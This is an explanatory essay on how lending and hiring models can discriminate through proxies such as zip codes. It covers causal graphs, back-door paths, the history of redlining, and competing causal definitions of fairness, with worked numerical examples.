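# Back-Door Paths and Proxies: How Algorithms Discriminate Through Zip Codes

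## Protected attributes, proxies and back-door paths

Proxy discrimination is unequal treatment that arises because a decision system uses one variable in place of another that should play no part in the decision. In the standard example, a lender deletes race from its data but keeps each applicant's zip code (the US postal code). It then trains a model on zip code, income and repayment history to estimate the chance that a borrower will default. Black and white Americans tend to live in different places, so zip code carries information about race, and the model's average estimates can still differ between the two groups. Race, like sex and religion, is a protected attribute, a trait on which decisions may not lawfully or fairly be based. Zip code is a proxy, a variable that is correlated with a protected attribute and can stand in for it.

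A blind model is one that does not receive the protected attribute. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, reports that few researchers think blindness is much of a safeguard, because machine learning can effectively recreate the missing attribute from the other inputs. It is harder to decide whether the resulting racial gap in scores is unfair when race did not cause the zip code. Zip code does not cause race either, and much of the link between the two comes from older causes, such as who an applicant's grandparents were and where banks and landlords let them live.

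An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) sets out the argument that a procedure can look wrongfully discriminatory yet be legitimate if a gap merely reflects a spurious correlation with race. But it also gives the denial of financial services by zip code as a classic example of wrongful discrimination through a non-causal feature. "Spurious" in this literature means non-causal, and a lender that relies on a spurious correlation can still deny someone a loan.

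### Causal graphs

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first can influence the second. The influence runs one way, as in a computer program, where changing a model's inputs can change its score but changing the score does not change the inputs. Tschantz cautions that an arrow does not guarantee an influence, since a model could receive the zip code, ignore it and return the same score for everyone. Finding out whether the zip code affects the score requires examining the model.

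A causal path is a chain of arrows that all point away from the protected attribute towards the result. Chiappa and Isaac (2019), in *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness*, use the example of college admissions, where gender (A) may affect admission (Y) directly or through the department an applicant chooses (D). The direct path A → Y is present if the college treats men and women differently when they have the same qualifications and apply to the same department. The indirect path A → D → Y is present if women apply more often to certain departments and those departments admit fewer people. Department choice is then a mediator, meaning that gender influences it and it influences admission. Chiappa and Isaac don't think the graph settles whether the indirect path is fair. A college might reasonably say that it isn't responsible for what people apply to study. That answer looks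 weaker if society discouraged women from some subjects, and it fails if the college cut admission rates in departments because women chose them.

Correlation also arises without any causal path. In another of Chiappa and Isaac's examples, age (C) influences both how much people exercise (A) and their heart health (Y), so it is a common cause, or confounder, of the two. The path A ← C → Y is a back-door path because it begins with an arrow pointing into A. It creates a correlation between exercise and heart health that is not due to any effect of exercise.

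A hypothetical example shows how large that correlation can get. Suppose a town has 500 young people and 500 old people, and 400 of the young and 100 of the old exercise. Suppose also that exercise has no effect on the heart, so 90% of the young and 50% of the old have healthy hearts whether or not they exercise. Then 410 of the 500 people who exercise (82%) have healthy hearts, compared with 290 of the 500 who don't (58%). Because of this 24-point gap, knowing whether someone exercises helps predict their heart health, even though persuading more people to exercise would not improve it.

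### Observing a value and setting it

The example depends on the difference between observing that a person exercises and making a person exercise. Researchers write the first as the conditional probability P(Y | A = a), the chance of Y among people who have A = a. They write the second as P(Y | do(A = a)), the chance of Y if someone set A to a for everyone. On the graph, this intervention deletes every arrow pointing into A and leaves the rest unchanged. Age no longer affects who exercises, so the back-door path disappears.

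Where C accounts for all the back-door paths and is not itself an effect of A, ordinary data can reveal what the intervention would do, by the back-door adjustment formula:

P(Y | do(A = a)) = Σ P(Y | A = a, C = c) × P(C = c), summed over the values c of C.

The formula averages the rate of good health among people with A = a across age groups, weighting each group by its share of the population. In the invented town this gives 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70% for both exercise and no exercise, so the effect is correctly zero. The formula requires data on C, which here is age. Without those data, it may be impossible to separate the causal part of a gap from the rest, however many people are in the dataset.

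### When a path is open

Whether a path carries correlation depends on what the analyst holds fixed. A path through a mediator or a common cause is open by default, and holding that middle variable fixed closes it. For example, comparing only people of the same age removes the correlation that age created.

By contrast, a path that contains a collider, a variable with two of the path's arrows pointing into it, is closed by default, and holding the collider fixed opens it. Suppose two unrelated illnesses each affect 10% of a town of 1,000 people, and the hospital admits everyone who has either. Of the 190 patients, 100 have the second illness, and only 10 of those also have the first. The other 90 must all have the first illness, or they would not have been admitted. Looking only at patients holds admission, the collider, fixed and creates a correlation between the illnesses that does not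 exist in the town as a whole. Holding fixed something the collider influences, such as the hospital bill, can do the same.

Back-door paths, which start with an arrow into A, get so much attention because they are the only source of non-causal correlation between A and Y as long as nobody opens a collider. Any other path starts with an arrow out of A. If all its arrows point toward Y, the path is causal. Otherwise, two arrowheads meet where the direction first reverses, and this collider closes the path.

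"Control for everything available" is bad advice because controlling for a variable can open a back-door path. In a graph from Chiappa and Isaac, C is a common cause on the path A ← C → Y and a collider on the path A ← E → C ← X → Y. Holding C fixed closes the first path but opens the second, so the analyst then has to hold X fixed too.

### The outcome, the prediction and the decision

Three quantities in the lending example are easy to confuse. The outcome Y is what actually happened, such as a borrower defaulting. The prediction Ŷ ("Y-hat") is the score that the trained model computes from its inputs to estimate Y. The decision is the action the lender takes based on that score, usually by comparing it with a threshold. For example, the lender might refuse anyone whose estimated risk of default exceeds 20%.

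Defaults (Y) result from jobs, illness, interest rates and luck, while even an accurate score (Ŷ) comes from a formula that someone chose. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) therefore treats prediction as adding a new mechanism to the graph, one that the designer controls. Ŷ receives arrows only from the model's inputs, so the paths that connect race to Ŷ may differ from those that connect race to Y.

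The choice of what to count as Y can itself put a group at a disadvantage. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, describes an employer who defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are on average poorer and live further from work, that definition puts them at a disadvantage even where they outperform colleagues in other respects. Sometimes Y is an earlier human decision. In the 1980s, a British medical school used admission files from previous years to build a program that sorted applications. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, as the earlier selectors apparently had. A lender can train a model on past approvals, which copies its loan officers' decisions, or on defaults, which it can observe only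 for people who got a loan.

The difference between observing a variable and setting it also applies to the prediction Ŷ. Tschantz's example is a parole board whose model predicts whether a prisoner will be reconvicted within five years, with 0 meaning no. P(Y = 0 | Ŷ = 0) is the share of prisoners with a favourable prediction who avoid reconviction. It measures the model's accuracy and can be calculated from the records. P(Y = 0 | do(Ŷ = 0)) is the share who would avoid reconviction if the board gave every prisoner a favourable prediction and released them all, an experiment no parole board is likely to run.

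Turning scores into decisions can also widen a gap. Suppose everyone in one neighbourhood has an estimated default risk of 19% and everyone in another has 21%. With a threshold of 20%, the lender approves everyone in the first neighbourhood and nobody in the second, although their estimated risks differ by only two percentage points. *Mind the Gap* (2024) gives a way to split the disparity after thresholding into a part inherited from the real outcome and a part that the optimisation procedure adds. At many banks an employee reads the score and then decides, but Zuiderveen Borgesius doubts that this changes much, since people tend to follow a computer's advice.

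### Why zip code and race go together in the United States

Redlining is the practice of denying people credit because of where they live, even if they personally qualify. Federal Reserve History's *Redlining* traces the federal version to the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which began insuring private mortgages in 1934. Its staff concluded that no loan was economically sound in a neighbourhood that was, or could become, home to Black people. The agency's 1938 manual warned of "infiltration of inharmonious racial groups" and recommended covenants, clauses in property deeds that barred occupants of other races. The Chicago Fed's *Revisiting How Two Federal Housing Agencies Propagated Redlining in the 1930s* (2022), which uses records of more than 16,000 loans in three cities, found that the FHA largely excluded Black homeowners from the start. In Baltimore, only 25 Black households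 received FHA-insured loans between 1935 and 1940, while hundreds received loans from another agency, the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC). Popular accounts usually blame the HOLC, whose maps marked most Black neighbourhoods in red, but it had made 90% of its loans before its mapping began and lent to Black homeowners roughly in proportion to their numbers. Its maps may still have done damage. *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC "Redlining" Maps* (Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder, 2021) found that the maps lowered home ownership and house values and increased segregation in later decades. How they did so is less clear, because the HOLC did not release them to private lenders, according to NBER's *Searching for the Origins of Redlining of Black Neighborhoods*.

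Segregation predates federal agencies' policies and outlived them. Congress banned racially motivated redlining in the Fair Housing Act of 1968, and in 1977 the Community Reinvestment Act affirmed that banks must serve the poorer communities where they operate. *The Changing Spatial Pattern of Metropolitan Racial Segregation, 1900-2020* (Carlson, Logan and Won) finds that Black-white segregation peaked around 1960 and has since fallen below its 1930 level. But separation between whole communities, both between cities and their suburbs and among suburbs, has barely changed since the 1960s, and by 2020 it accounted for nearly half of the total. This matters for zip codes because they are closer in size to communities than to city blocks. *Metropolitan Segregation* (Logan and Stults, 2021) reports that the index of dissimilarity, roughly the percentage of one group that would have to move for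 the two groups to be evenly spread across neighbourhoods, was 79 in the 1960s and 1970s and 55 in 2020. In metropolitan areas in 2020, the typical white resident's neighbourhood was 69% white and 9% Black, and the typical Black resident's was 34% white and 41% Black. An address is therefore evidence about race, though its strength varies considerably from place to place.

### The graph for the zip-code case

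A stands for race, Z for zip code, and C for the history behind both, meaning the ancestry that gives a person their race and the places where earlier institutions let their family live. The lender's model takes Z as an input.

```
          C  (family and neighbourhood history)
         / \
        v   v
 (race) A   Z (zip code) ---> Ŷ (score) ---> decision
```

Race (A) is associated with the score (Ŷ) through the path A ← C → Z → Ŷ. This is a back-door path because it begins with an arrow into A, and it is open because it contains no collider. The outcome Y, default, has no fixed place in the graph. Zip code (Z) might influence it, C might influence it by another path, or neither might.

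Suppose the score is 10% for everyone in a northern zip code and 20% for everyone in a southern one, and that three-quarters of Black applicants and one-quarter of white applicants live in the southern one. The average score is then 17.5% for Black applicants and 12.5% for white applicants, although there is no gap within either zip code. Changing the race on an application doesn't affect the score, because race is not an input, but changing the zip code moves it by ten percentage points. In this graph, the whole five-point gap is a spurious effect, the part of a gap that arises through back-door paths.

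Real models have more inputs, so the zip code needs the same care as exercise did. Learning that an applicant lives in the south gives evidence about their income, which may be a second input, but changing the zip code on the form does not change their income. Tschantz makes the general point that observing one input and setting it give different answers unless the analyst fixes all the inputs at once.

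The drawing's most important assumption, that no arrow runs from A to Z, can be challenged. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) defines a proxy as a descendant of the protected attribute, meaning a variable that can be reached from it by following the arrows. On that definition the graph reads A → Z → Ŷ and the path is causal. History gives this version some support. When the FHA kept a Black family out of a new suburb in 1940, the family's race did affect its address, and an estate agent who steers buyers by race today creates the same arrow. Chiappa and Isaac themselves, when they discuss a tool that predicts reoffending, put neighbourhood on a causal path from race to arrest, through its effect on where police patrol.

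Plečko and Bareinboim join race and location with a two-headed arrow, which stands for correlation from unmeasured causes, and do not claim that either influences the other. They also criticise a stricter convention, under which the list of protected attributes must include all of the attribute's own causes, so that if race is protected, the mother's race is too. Under that rule part of C becomes protected, and the route from C through the zip code to the score becomes an ordinary causal path. Plečko and Bareinboim correctly object that nobody can usually measure all those causes. But the convention does account for the fact that a grandmother's exclusion from a suburb was discrimination by race, even if the race was hers and not the applicant's.

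Both arrows probably exist to some degree. The common-cause version fits best for people whose address depends on where their families already lived. Fairness is hardest to judge in this version, since researchers disagree about whether a gap along such a path is unfair even in real decisions. Data on A, Z and Ŷ cannot distinguish the two drawings, because both allow exactly the same correlations when C is unmeasured. The same lender, with the same scores, would therefore break a rule against causal paths from race under only one of the drawings.

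## Gaps in real decisions that run through non-causal paths

The simplest version of the disagreement involves no model. *Fairness in Decision-Making* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2017) describes a company sued for religious discrimination in hiring. Its database holds each applicant's religious belief, education and home location. In this invented society, more education makes people less religious, and believers tend to live near religious institutions so they can take part in their activities. The company considers only education and hires the applicants who have more of it. Believers have less education on average, so the company hires fewer of them.

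Let A be belief, C education and Y hiring. The gap comes from the back-door path A ← C → Y, in which education plays the same role as age in the exercise and heart health example. Y is the actual hiring decision, not a model's estimate of it. Belief influences where people live, which makes location a mediator, but location adds nothing to the gap because the company ignores it.

The court asks for records of past applications, which show a large difference between believers and non-believers. The company attributes the difference to education. An expert witness checks this explanation with six standard causal measures and is surprised that none of them detects any discrimination.

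### The simulation

Zhang and Bareinboim simulated an extreme version of the dispute with 5,000 samples. Half the applicants have higher education and are non-believers, and the other half are believers without higher education. The company therefore hires every non-believer and no believers, a gap of −1 on a scale where 0 means equal hiring rates.

| Measure | Question it answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
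| Total effect | How would the hiring rate change if someone made everybody a believer instead of a non-believer? | −0.014 |
| Effect of treatment on the treated | How would it change for the people who are in fact non-believers? | 0 |
| Natural direct effect | How would it change if their location stayed as it would be for non-believers? | 0.015 |
| Controlled direct effect | How would it change with education and location both fixed? | 0 |
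| Natural indirect effect | How would it change if only location shifted, as it would for believers? | 0.02 |
| Quantitative input influence | How much does hiring change if someone redraws belief at random? | −0.33 |
| Spurious effect | How would believers have fared as non-believers, compared with actual non-believers? | −1 |

Zhang and Bareinboim's own measure, the spurious effect, accounts for the whole gap. The other measures are near zero because each is based on a hypothetical change in a person's belief, and in this society changing a person's belief doesn't change their schooling.

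The −0.33 is probably a misprint, since Zhang and Bareinboim describe all the older measures as statistically zero. They also prove that this measure must be zero when belief has no direct influence on the decision and the data include everything that does, which is the case here.

A bigger problem is that no court could get these results from the company's files alone. In the simulated data, every believer has low education and every non-believer has high education, so a company that rejected people for being religious would leave the same records. To tell the two companies apart, the expert would need to see what happened to an educated believer or an uneducated non-believer, and the data include neither. The zeros are correct for the rule that Zhang and Bareinboim wrote into the simulation, but calculating them requires knowing that rule.

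A less extreme version avoids this. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 applicants have a degree, and that 150 of those 500 are believers, compared with 350 of the 500 applicants without a degree. The company hires everyone with a degree and nobody else, so it hires 150 of the 500 believers (30%) and 350 of the 500 non-believers (70%), a gap of 40 percentage points. The records now include 150 believers with degrees, all of whom were hired, and 150 non-believers without degrees, none of whom were. The back-door adjustment formula gives a hiring rate of 50% for either belief, so the causal effect is zero and the whole gap is spurious.

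### What "spurious discrimination" means

Zhang and Bareinboim call a gap of this kind spurious discrimination. They divide discrimination into direct and indirect, and divide the indirect kind into effects through mediators and effects through back-door paths. Their main example of indirect discrimination is redlining, which they also mention as a case where the link to the protected attribute runs through confounders. On their account, a lender's use of zip codes and this company's use of education belong in the same category.

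They use "spurious discrimination" to name the route a gap takes, and someone still has to decide whether the company did anything wrong. They define indirect discrimination as treating people on the basis of "inadequately justified factors" related to the protected attribute. They also state that the path from belief through education to hiring is justified because education is critical to the company's success.

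### Why the gap might not count as discrimination

Chiappa and Isaac use the same scenario, with the same arrow from education to belief, and conclude that back-door paths are "not problematic". They explain that the hiring decision rests only on education. Their conclusion also follows from how they define unfairness, because they call a dataset unfair when it contains an unfair causal path, and a back-door path is not causal.

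Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua, in *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination*, apply a similar rule to audits meant for courts. In their example, the protected attribute is political belief, and socio-economic status is a common cause because richer applicants are more likely to be conservative and can also afford better schools and training. They conclude that the gap along this path "should not be counted as actual discrimination".

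Separating out the non-causal part of a gap has practical value. In the paper's simulated data, the employer hires 28.9% of liberals and 37.3% of conservatives, a gap of 8.4 points, yet the total causal effect of being liberal is slightly positive, at 2.7 points. The employer's direct bias against liberals lowers their hiring rate by 11.7 points, while their greater community service raises it by 13.5 points and where they live raises it by 2.7. (These effects don't add up exactly to the total because the model isn't linear.) Looking only at the raw gap would give the wrong direction for the total effect and hide the fact that the direct bias is larger than the gap. The published procedure for generating the data mistakenly draws belief and status independently of each other. That would leave no back-door path and make the raw gap equal to the total effect, so the numbers presumably come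 from a version that linked the two.

The best argument for this side is that no applicant would have received a different answer by changing religion. A rejected believer can't point to a non-believer with the same education who got the job, because there is no such person. The company also had no part in making education and belief go together. This argument relies on the idea that someone suffers direct racial discrimination only if her race causes the worse treatment. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) describes that idea as common sense that social scientists, computer scientists and US courts all rely on, but says it is hard to spell out precisely. But the principle covers direct discrimination, which nobody accuses this company of, so it leaves open whether a back-door gap is wrong in some other way.

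To close the gap by hiring the same share of each group for the same 500 jobs, the company with 1,000 applicants would also have to turn away 100 non-believers with degrees and hire 100 believers without them, or stop using education as a criterion. If the work needs a degree, both options are bad. Zhang and Bareinboim share this worry. When they discuss affirmative action, they describe a policy that lets in believers without the necessary education as reverse discrimination.

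Many researchers still treat back-door gaps as something to remove before the main analysis. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) lets an expert label each pathway as fair, unfair or spurious, so a pathway labelled spurious is never judged fair or unfair. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) calls the back-door part confounding bias, which the analyst removes by adjusting for the common causes. This adjustment is the right way to estimate the causal effect of the protected attribute, but it answers the question about fairness only if nothing except a causal effect can be unfair.

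### Why the gap might still need justifying

*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020) catalogues the definitions of fairness that researchers have proposed. It includes a graph in which a complex historical process shapes both a person's race and their socio-economic status at birth, and both affect whether an employer hires them. The zip-code graph is similar, but has neighbourhood in place of status at birth.

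Most causal definitions permit the back-door gap in this graph. Some require that a decision would have been the same if the person's race had been different. Others forbid only the direct path from race to the decision, or only the paths that an analyst has marked as unfair. All of them cover only paths that lead out of race, so they permit any gap that arises through status at birth, but this does not show that the gap is harmless.

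Definitions of health disparity, on the other hand, include back-door paths. Mitchell and colleagues don't say why, but the difference makes sense given what the definitions are for. A public health official who wants to know how much worse off one group is has no reason to subtract the part that comes from being born poor, and that part may be the most useful to work on. In another of Zhang and Bareinboim's simulations, for example, the gap between two groups was 0.352. Closing the direct path cut it to 0.277, closing the path through a mediator cut it to 0.306, and closing the back-door path cut it to 0.121. Zhang and Bareinboim chose the strength of each influence themselves, so the result shows only that the back-door part can be the largest, not that it usually is.

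The case for holding employers to the wider standard starts with the burden on believers, which is the same whether education affects belief or belief affects education. The company also chose its own criterion and could choose another. If the job needs a degree, the company should find it easy to explain why. If it asks for degrees out of habit when it hires warehouse staff, it shuts out most believers and would lose nothing by dropping the requirement.

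On this view, a back-door gap isn't automatically wrong, but the company must justify it. That requirement seems modest and unlikely to hurt an honest employer. US law has a version of it in the business necessity defence, which lets an employer or lender keep a rule with unequal effects if it needs the rule for a legitimate purpose.

Requiring an employer to justify a degree requirement also avoids having to guess which causal diagram is correct. In some communities, faith influences how long people stay in school, which makes education a mediator and the path from belief to hiring causal. The employer has to justify the requirement whether or not the path is causal.

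### Address in place of education

Suppose a second company hires every applicant from the north of a city and none from the south. The south has more congregations and religious schools, and growing up there makes people more likely to be religious. As before, 150 of the 500 northern applicants and 350 of the 500 southern ones are believers, so the company hires 30% of believers and 70% of non-believers.

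The graph is again A ← C → Y, with address as C. Changing religion would not have changed the answer any applicant received, so the causal effect of belief is again zero and the spurious effect accounts for all 40 points. But few people would excuse the second company as readily as the first. Chiappa and Isaac's observation that the decision rests only on the common cause also applies to the second company, so a rule that excuses every back-door path must excuse it too.

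Binkyte and colleagues also discuss address in their hiring example, and they think an employer cannot justify choosing applicants by where they live. In their graph, address is a mediator because political belief influences where a candidate lives. If living somewhere had shaped the candidate's beliefs instead, the path through address would be a confounding path, and under their rule the auditor would leave it out, even though the employer would have done exactly the same thing.

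This problem doesn't come up with education, which may be why it is easy to miss. If education is a common cause, it lies on a path that Binkyte and colleagues exclude. If it is a mediator, it would presumably be what they call an explaining variable, like community service, which an employer may legitimately consider. The company is cleared of discrimination in both cases. With address, the company is cleared if address is a common cause but not if it is a mediator.

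In practice, both arrows are likely to exist. People who grow up in a religious district often take up the religion, and religious people move to be near their congregation, as they do in Zhang and Bareinboim's story. An auditor who followed the rule strictly would have to split the second company's 40-point gap into a part that counts and a part that doesn't, even though the company made one decision for one reason.

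Cases like this are plausible. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) uses Zhang and Bareinboim's three-way split and gives birthplace as an example of a common cause of race and a recidivism score, which estimates how likely someone is to reoffend. People have about as little control over their birthplace as over their race. Calling birthplace's contribution non-causal doesn't explain why it should count against a defendant.

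A defender of the exemption could reply that the second company's real fault is using a pointless criterion, which is unfair to everyone from the south, whatever they believe. That's partly right, since the 150 southern non-believers also lose out for no good reason. But the reply doesn't address the complaint that the company's arbitrariness falls mostly on people of one religion. A company that picked applicants by the last digit of their phone number would be just as arbitrary, but it would leave no gap between believers and non-believers.

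### Where the reason comes in

Since the two companies have the same graph and the same numbers, any difference between them must come from something else. The obvious candidate is each company's reason for using its variable. The first company can use education to help judge whether an applicant can do the job. Address might also be relevant to the second company's job, for instance if staff have to reach the site within 20 minutes in an emergency, and its position would then look much better.

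Plečko and Bareinboim make this reason a formal input to the test for disparate impact. The analyst first lists the variables the decision-maker may legitimately rely on, and any gap that runs through a listed variable doesn't count. In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023), every difference between the groups counts as discriminatory if the list is empty, and only the direct effect counts if the list includes both the common causes and the mediators. On this approach, the two companies differ because education goes on the list and address, without some special reason, does not.

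The list is only as good as the reasoning behind it, though. In one of Plečko and Bareinboim's worked examples, an analyst examines the salaries of US government employees in 2018 and finds that men earn on average $14,000 a year more than women. She attributes about $1,675 of this to the correlation of gender with age, race and nationality, and decides that this part isn't discriminatory. Plečko and Bareinboim give no reason for her decision, which is a strange one to make about race. If women in government jobs were more often Black than the men were, and the government paid Black staff less for the same work, part of the $1,675 would be due to racial discrimination, even though it wouldn't be an effect of gender.

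It helps to make the list one variable at a time. *PopResume* (2026), a dataset for auditing AI systems that screen résumés, does this for mediators, which it divides into qualifications and demographic proxies. Without that division, an auditor who sees an indirect effect can't tell whether it reflects legitimate differences in qualifications or discrimination by proxy. The education and address examples suggest that common causes need the same treatment, since the term "spurious" also lumps them together.

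Basing a decision on a variable that is plainly relevant to the job may not settle whether the decision is discriminatory. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a startup that hires accountants based on a test. Older candidates do better on it, and women do better than men of the same age. But women tend to leave the profession earlier, so the women who apply are younger. Women's better performance at a given age raises their hiring rate by about 14 percentage points and their lower age lowers it by about 14, so the startup hires men and women at the same rate.

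Plečko and Bareinboim think that whether this is acceptable depends on why the women left. If they chose to move on to other careers, the cancellation might be fine. If the profession drove them out, it could reasonably count as unfair, even though the test, the graph and the data would all be the same. Even then, a new startup probably had no part in driving anyone out, so it is hard to blame it for using a good test. An established firm that had pushed out its own female accountants and then used the same test would be much easier to blame, because it would have helped create the age difference that now counts against female applicants.

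## Why a trained model changes the answer

The companies in the hiring disputes chose their own criteria, so a court could ask them for their reasons. Nobody chooses how much a zip code counts in a trained model. Training sets the weights to bring the scores as close as possible to past outcomes, and an input gets weight if it helps with that, whatever the source of its correlation with Y. A zip code can therefore have a large effect on the scores even if it had no effect on past decisions.

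Chiappa and Isaac defend back-door paths by arguing that the employer's decision depends only on education. A lender could also truthfully say that its model's scores depend only on zip code. But the model might have learned to use zip code only because earlier loan officers rejected people for their race.

### How a zip code gets its weight

Suppose past outcomes followed a simple formula:

Y = b₀ + b₁A + b₂Z + e

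Here b₁ is the effect of race, b₂ is the effect of the zip code, and e stands for everything else, which is uncorrelated with both. A lender deletes race from its data and fits Ŷ = w₀ + wZ by least squares, the method that minimises the average squared difference between Ŷ and Y. The best weight for the zip code is then

w = Cov(Z, Y) / Var(Z)

The covariance on top measures how far Z and Y rise and fall together, and the variance below measures how much Z varies. Substituting the formula for Y gives

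w = b₂ + b₁ × d, where d = Cov(Z, A) / Var(Z)

If race and zip code each take the values 0 and 1, d is the difference between the two zip codes in the share of residents with A = 1. So the weight is the zip code's own effect plus the effect of race multiplied by the degree of segregation. Even if the zip code has no effect of its own (b₂ = 0), the model gives it weight as long as race mattered and the city is segregated.

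Econometricians call the second part omitted-variable bias. Collecting more records doesn't reduce it, because w is the best weight for the whole population, not an inaccurate estimate of it. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, describe proxy discrimination as a form of this bias in which the protected attribute is the omitted variable. They trace the same logic to a 2007 US Federal Trade Commission investigation into whether credit-based insurance scores stood in for race and neighbourhood income.

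The algebra works the same way with other inputs in the model. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, imagine loan clerks who set interest rates by subtracting the applicant's relative salary, S, from a base rate, b₀. Some clerks also subtract A, which is positive for white applicants and negative for everyone else, so their rule is Y = b₀ − S − A. They ignore the zip code, Z. Suppose a lender trains a model on these clerks' decisions without A. If all the variables are on the same scale, A has a correlation of r with zip code, and salary is unrelated to both, the model becomes Ŷ = b₀ − S − rZ. Salary keeps its weight, and zip code gets a fraction r of the weight that race had. Grabowicz and colleagues compare the result to redlining.

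### Three histories that produce the same model

The omitted variable can be something other than race. An invented city with 1,000 past loan applicants shows why that causes trouble. Half of the applicants come from families that older institutions confined to the south of the city (C = 1), and half do not (C = 0). The first group is 80% Black (A = 1) and 20% white (A = 0), and the second is 20% Black and 80% white. In the first group, 90% of applicants still live in the southern zip code (Z = 1), and in the second, 90% live in the northern one (Z = 0). The southern zip code therefore has 370 Black and 130 white applicants, and the northern one has 130 Black and 370 white applicants.

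Y represents the loan officers' past approvals. In the first world, the officers approved 70% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants, wherever they lived. In the second, approval depended only on family history, perhaps through inherited wealth. In the third, it depended only on zip code.

| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What past approvals depended on | Race | Family history | Zip code |
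| Past approval rates | 70% white, 50% Black | 66% if C = 0, 54% if C = 1 | 64.8% north, 55.2% south |
| Racial gap in past approvals | 20 points | 7.2 points | 4.6 points |
| Effect of the zip code on past approvals | None | None | 9.6 points |
| Model's scores | 0.648 north, 0.552 south | 0.648 north, 0.552 south | 0.648 north, 0.552 south |
| Effect of the zip code on the score | 9.6 points | 9.6 points | 9.6 points |
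| Racial gap in average scores | 4.6 points | 4.6 points | 4.6 points |

A model that receives only the zip code produces the same scores in all three worlds. In the first, the officers approved 185 of the 370 Black southerners and 91 of the 130 white ones, or 276 of 500 (55.2%). The effect of race is −0.20 and the southern zip code has 48 percentage points more Black residents, so the formula gives a gap between the zip codes of −0.20 × 0.48 = −0.096. In the second world, the omitted variable is family history, with an effect of −0.12. The share of people with C = 1 is 80 percentage points higher in the south, and −0.12 × 0.80 is again −0.096. In the third, there is no omitted variable, and −0.096 is the effect of the zip code itself.

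Training picks up any correlation between Z and Y, whether it comes from Z ← C → A → Y, as in the first world, Z ← C → Y, as in the second, or Z → Y, as in the third. In all three worlds, race is then associated with the trained model's score along the same back-door path, A ← C → Z → Ŷ. An auditor who looks only at how race connects to the score misses the path that gave the zip code its weight. The lender can't tell the worlds apart either, unless it also has data on race or family history.

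### How racial bias turns into a back-door gap

The first world is the worst case for a rule that excuses back-door paths. Zhang and Bareinboim's three-way split of a gap makes this precise. Let Y(0) be the outcome a person would have had if someone had set their race to white. The version of the spurious effect in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* is

SE = P(Y(0) | A = 1) − P(Y(0) | A = 0)

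The spurious effect compares how the two groups would have fared if everybody had counted as white. In the first world, the officers would have approved 70% of both groups, so the spurious effect on past approvals is zero and the whole 20-point gap is a direct effect of race. For the scores, setting everyone's race to white doesn't change anyone's zip code, so it doesn't change anyone's score. Black applicants still average 57.7% and white applicants 62.3%, so the whole 4.6-point gap is spurious, and the direct and indirect effects are both zero.

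The officers discriminated directly by race, and the lender trained a model on their decisions, yet race has no causal path to the model's decisions. Anyone who holds that only causal paths can be unfair has to judge this model fair.

Deleting race shrank the gap in scores from 20 points to 4.6. When race was the only thing that mattered, the blind model keeps a share of the original gap equal to the squared correlation between race and the score's input, here 0.48² = 0.23. A proxy with a correlation of 0.9 would leave a gap of 16.2 points, and dozens of inputs combined in a model can correlate with race much more strongly than one zip code does.

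A threshold also undoes the improvement. If the lender approves everyone with a score above 0.6, it approves the whole north and refuses the whole south. It then approves 74% of white applicants and 26% of Black applicants, a gap of 48 points, which is more than twice the gap under the openly biased officers.

The bias also affects different people after training. The officers approved 91 of the 130 white southerners and 65 of the 130 Black northerners. The lender approves none of the white southerners and all of the Black northerners. A white applicant in the south scores 55.2% because most of the neighbours are Black. The Federal Housing Administration did something close to this in the 1930s, when it judged neighbourhoods by who lived there. The officers discriminated against individuals, and training on their decisions produced a system that redlines, although nobody decided that it should.

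### Why the model is counterfactually fair

The best-known causal definition of fairness has the same blind spot. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Formally, for a person with attribute a and other data x, and for any other value a′,

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

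where Ŷ(a′) is the score the person would have had if A had been a′. Working this out takes three steps. The analyst infers the person's unmeasured background from what the data show, then changes A to a′ in the causal model, and then recomputes everything that A influences while leaving the background alone.

For a Black applicant in the southern zip code, the analyst infers that family history is probably C = 1, changes the applicant's race to white and recomputes the score. Race doesn't influence family history or the zip code in this graph, so the score stays at 0.552. The model satisfies the definition for every applicant in all three worlds. Kusner and colleagues prove that any prediction is counterfactually fair if it depends only on variables that the protected attribute does not influence. How the model uses those variables makes no difference, so a model that refused everyone in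 the south would pass too.

The training method that Kusner and colleagues recommend doesn't help here either. It predicts Y using only unmeasured background variables and inputs that A does not influence. They say this removes historical biases as a by-product, which is true if the permitted inputs are uncorrelated with A. Kusner and colleagues do expect demographic attributes such as race to have no common causes with the outcome. But in the first world the only permitted input is the zip code, which is correlated with race, and training on it to predict Y gives exactly the biased model.

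Counterfactual fairness is much harder to satisfy when race affects the inputs. Kusner and colleagues tested it on data from 21,790 law students at 163 US law schools, using entrance test scores and earlier grades to predict first-year grades. They assumed that race affects all three. When they changed students' race in a simulation based on that assumption, the predictions shifted even for a model that left out race and sex, because the test scores and earlier grades carried the effect of race. The shift was smaller than for a model that used race and sex. Leaving them out raised the typical prediction error only from 0.873 to 0.894, and the two counterfactually fair models had errors of 0.918 and 0.929.

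So the verdict depends on whether the lender's graph includes the disputed arrow from race to zip code. In another example, about predicting arrests, Kusner and colleagues draw that arrow because housing was historically segregated. If the lender's graph included it, the zip-code model would fail the test.

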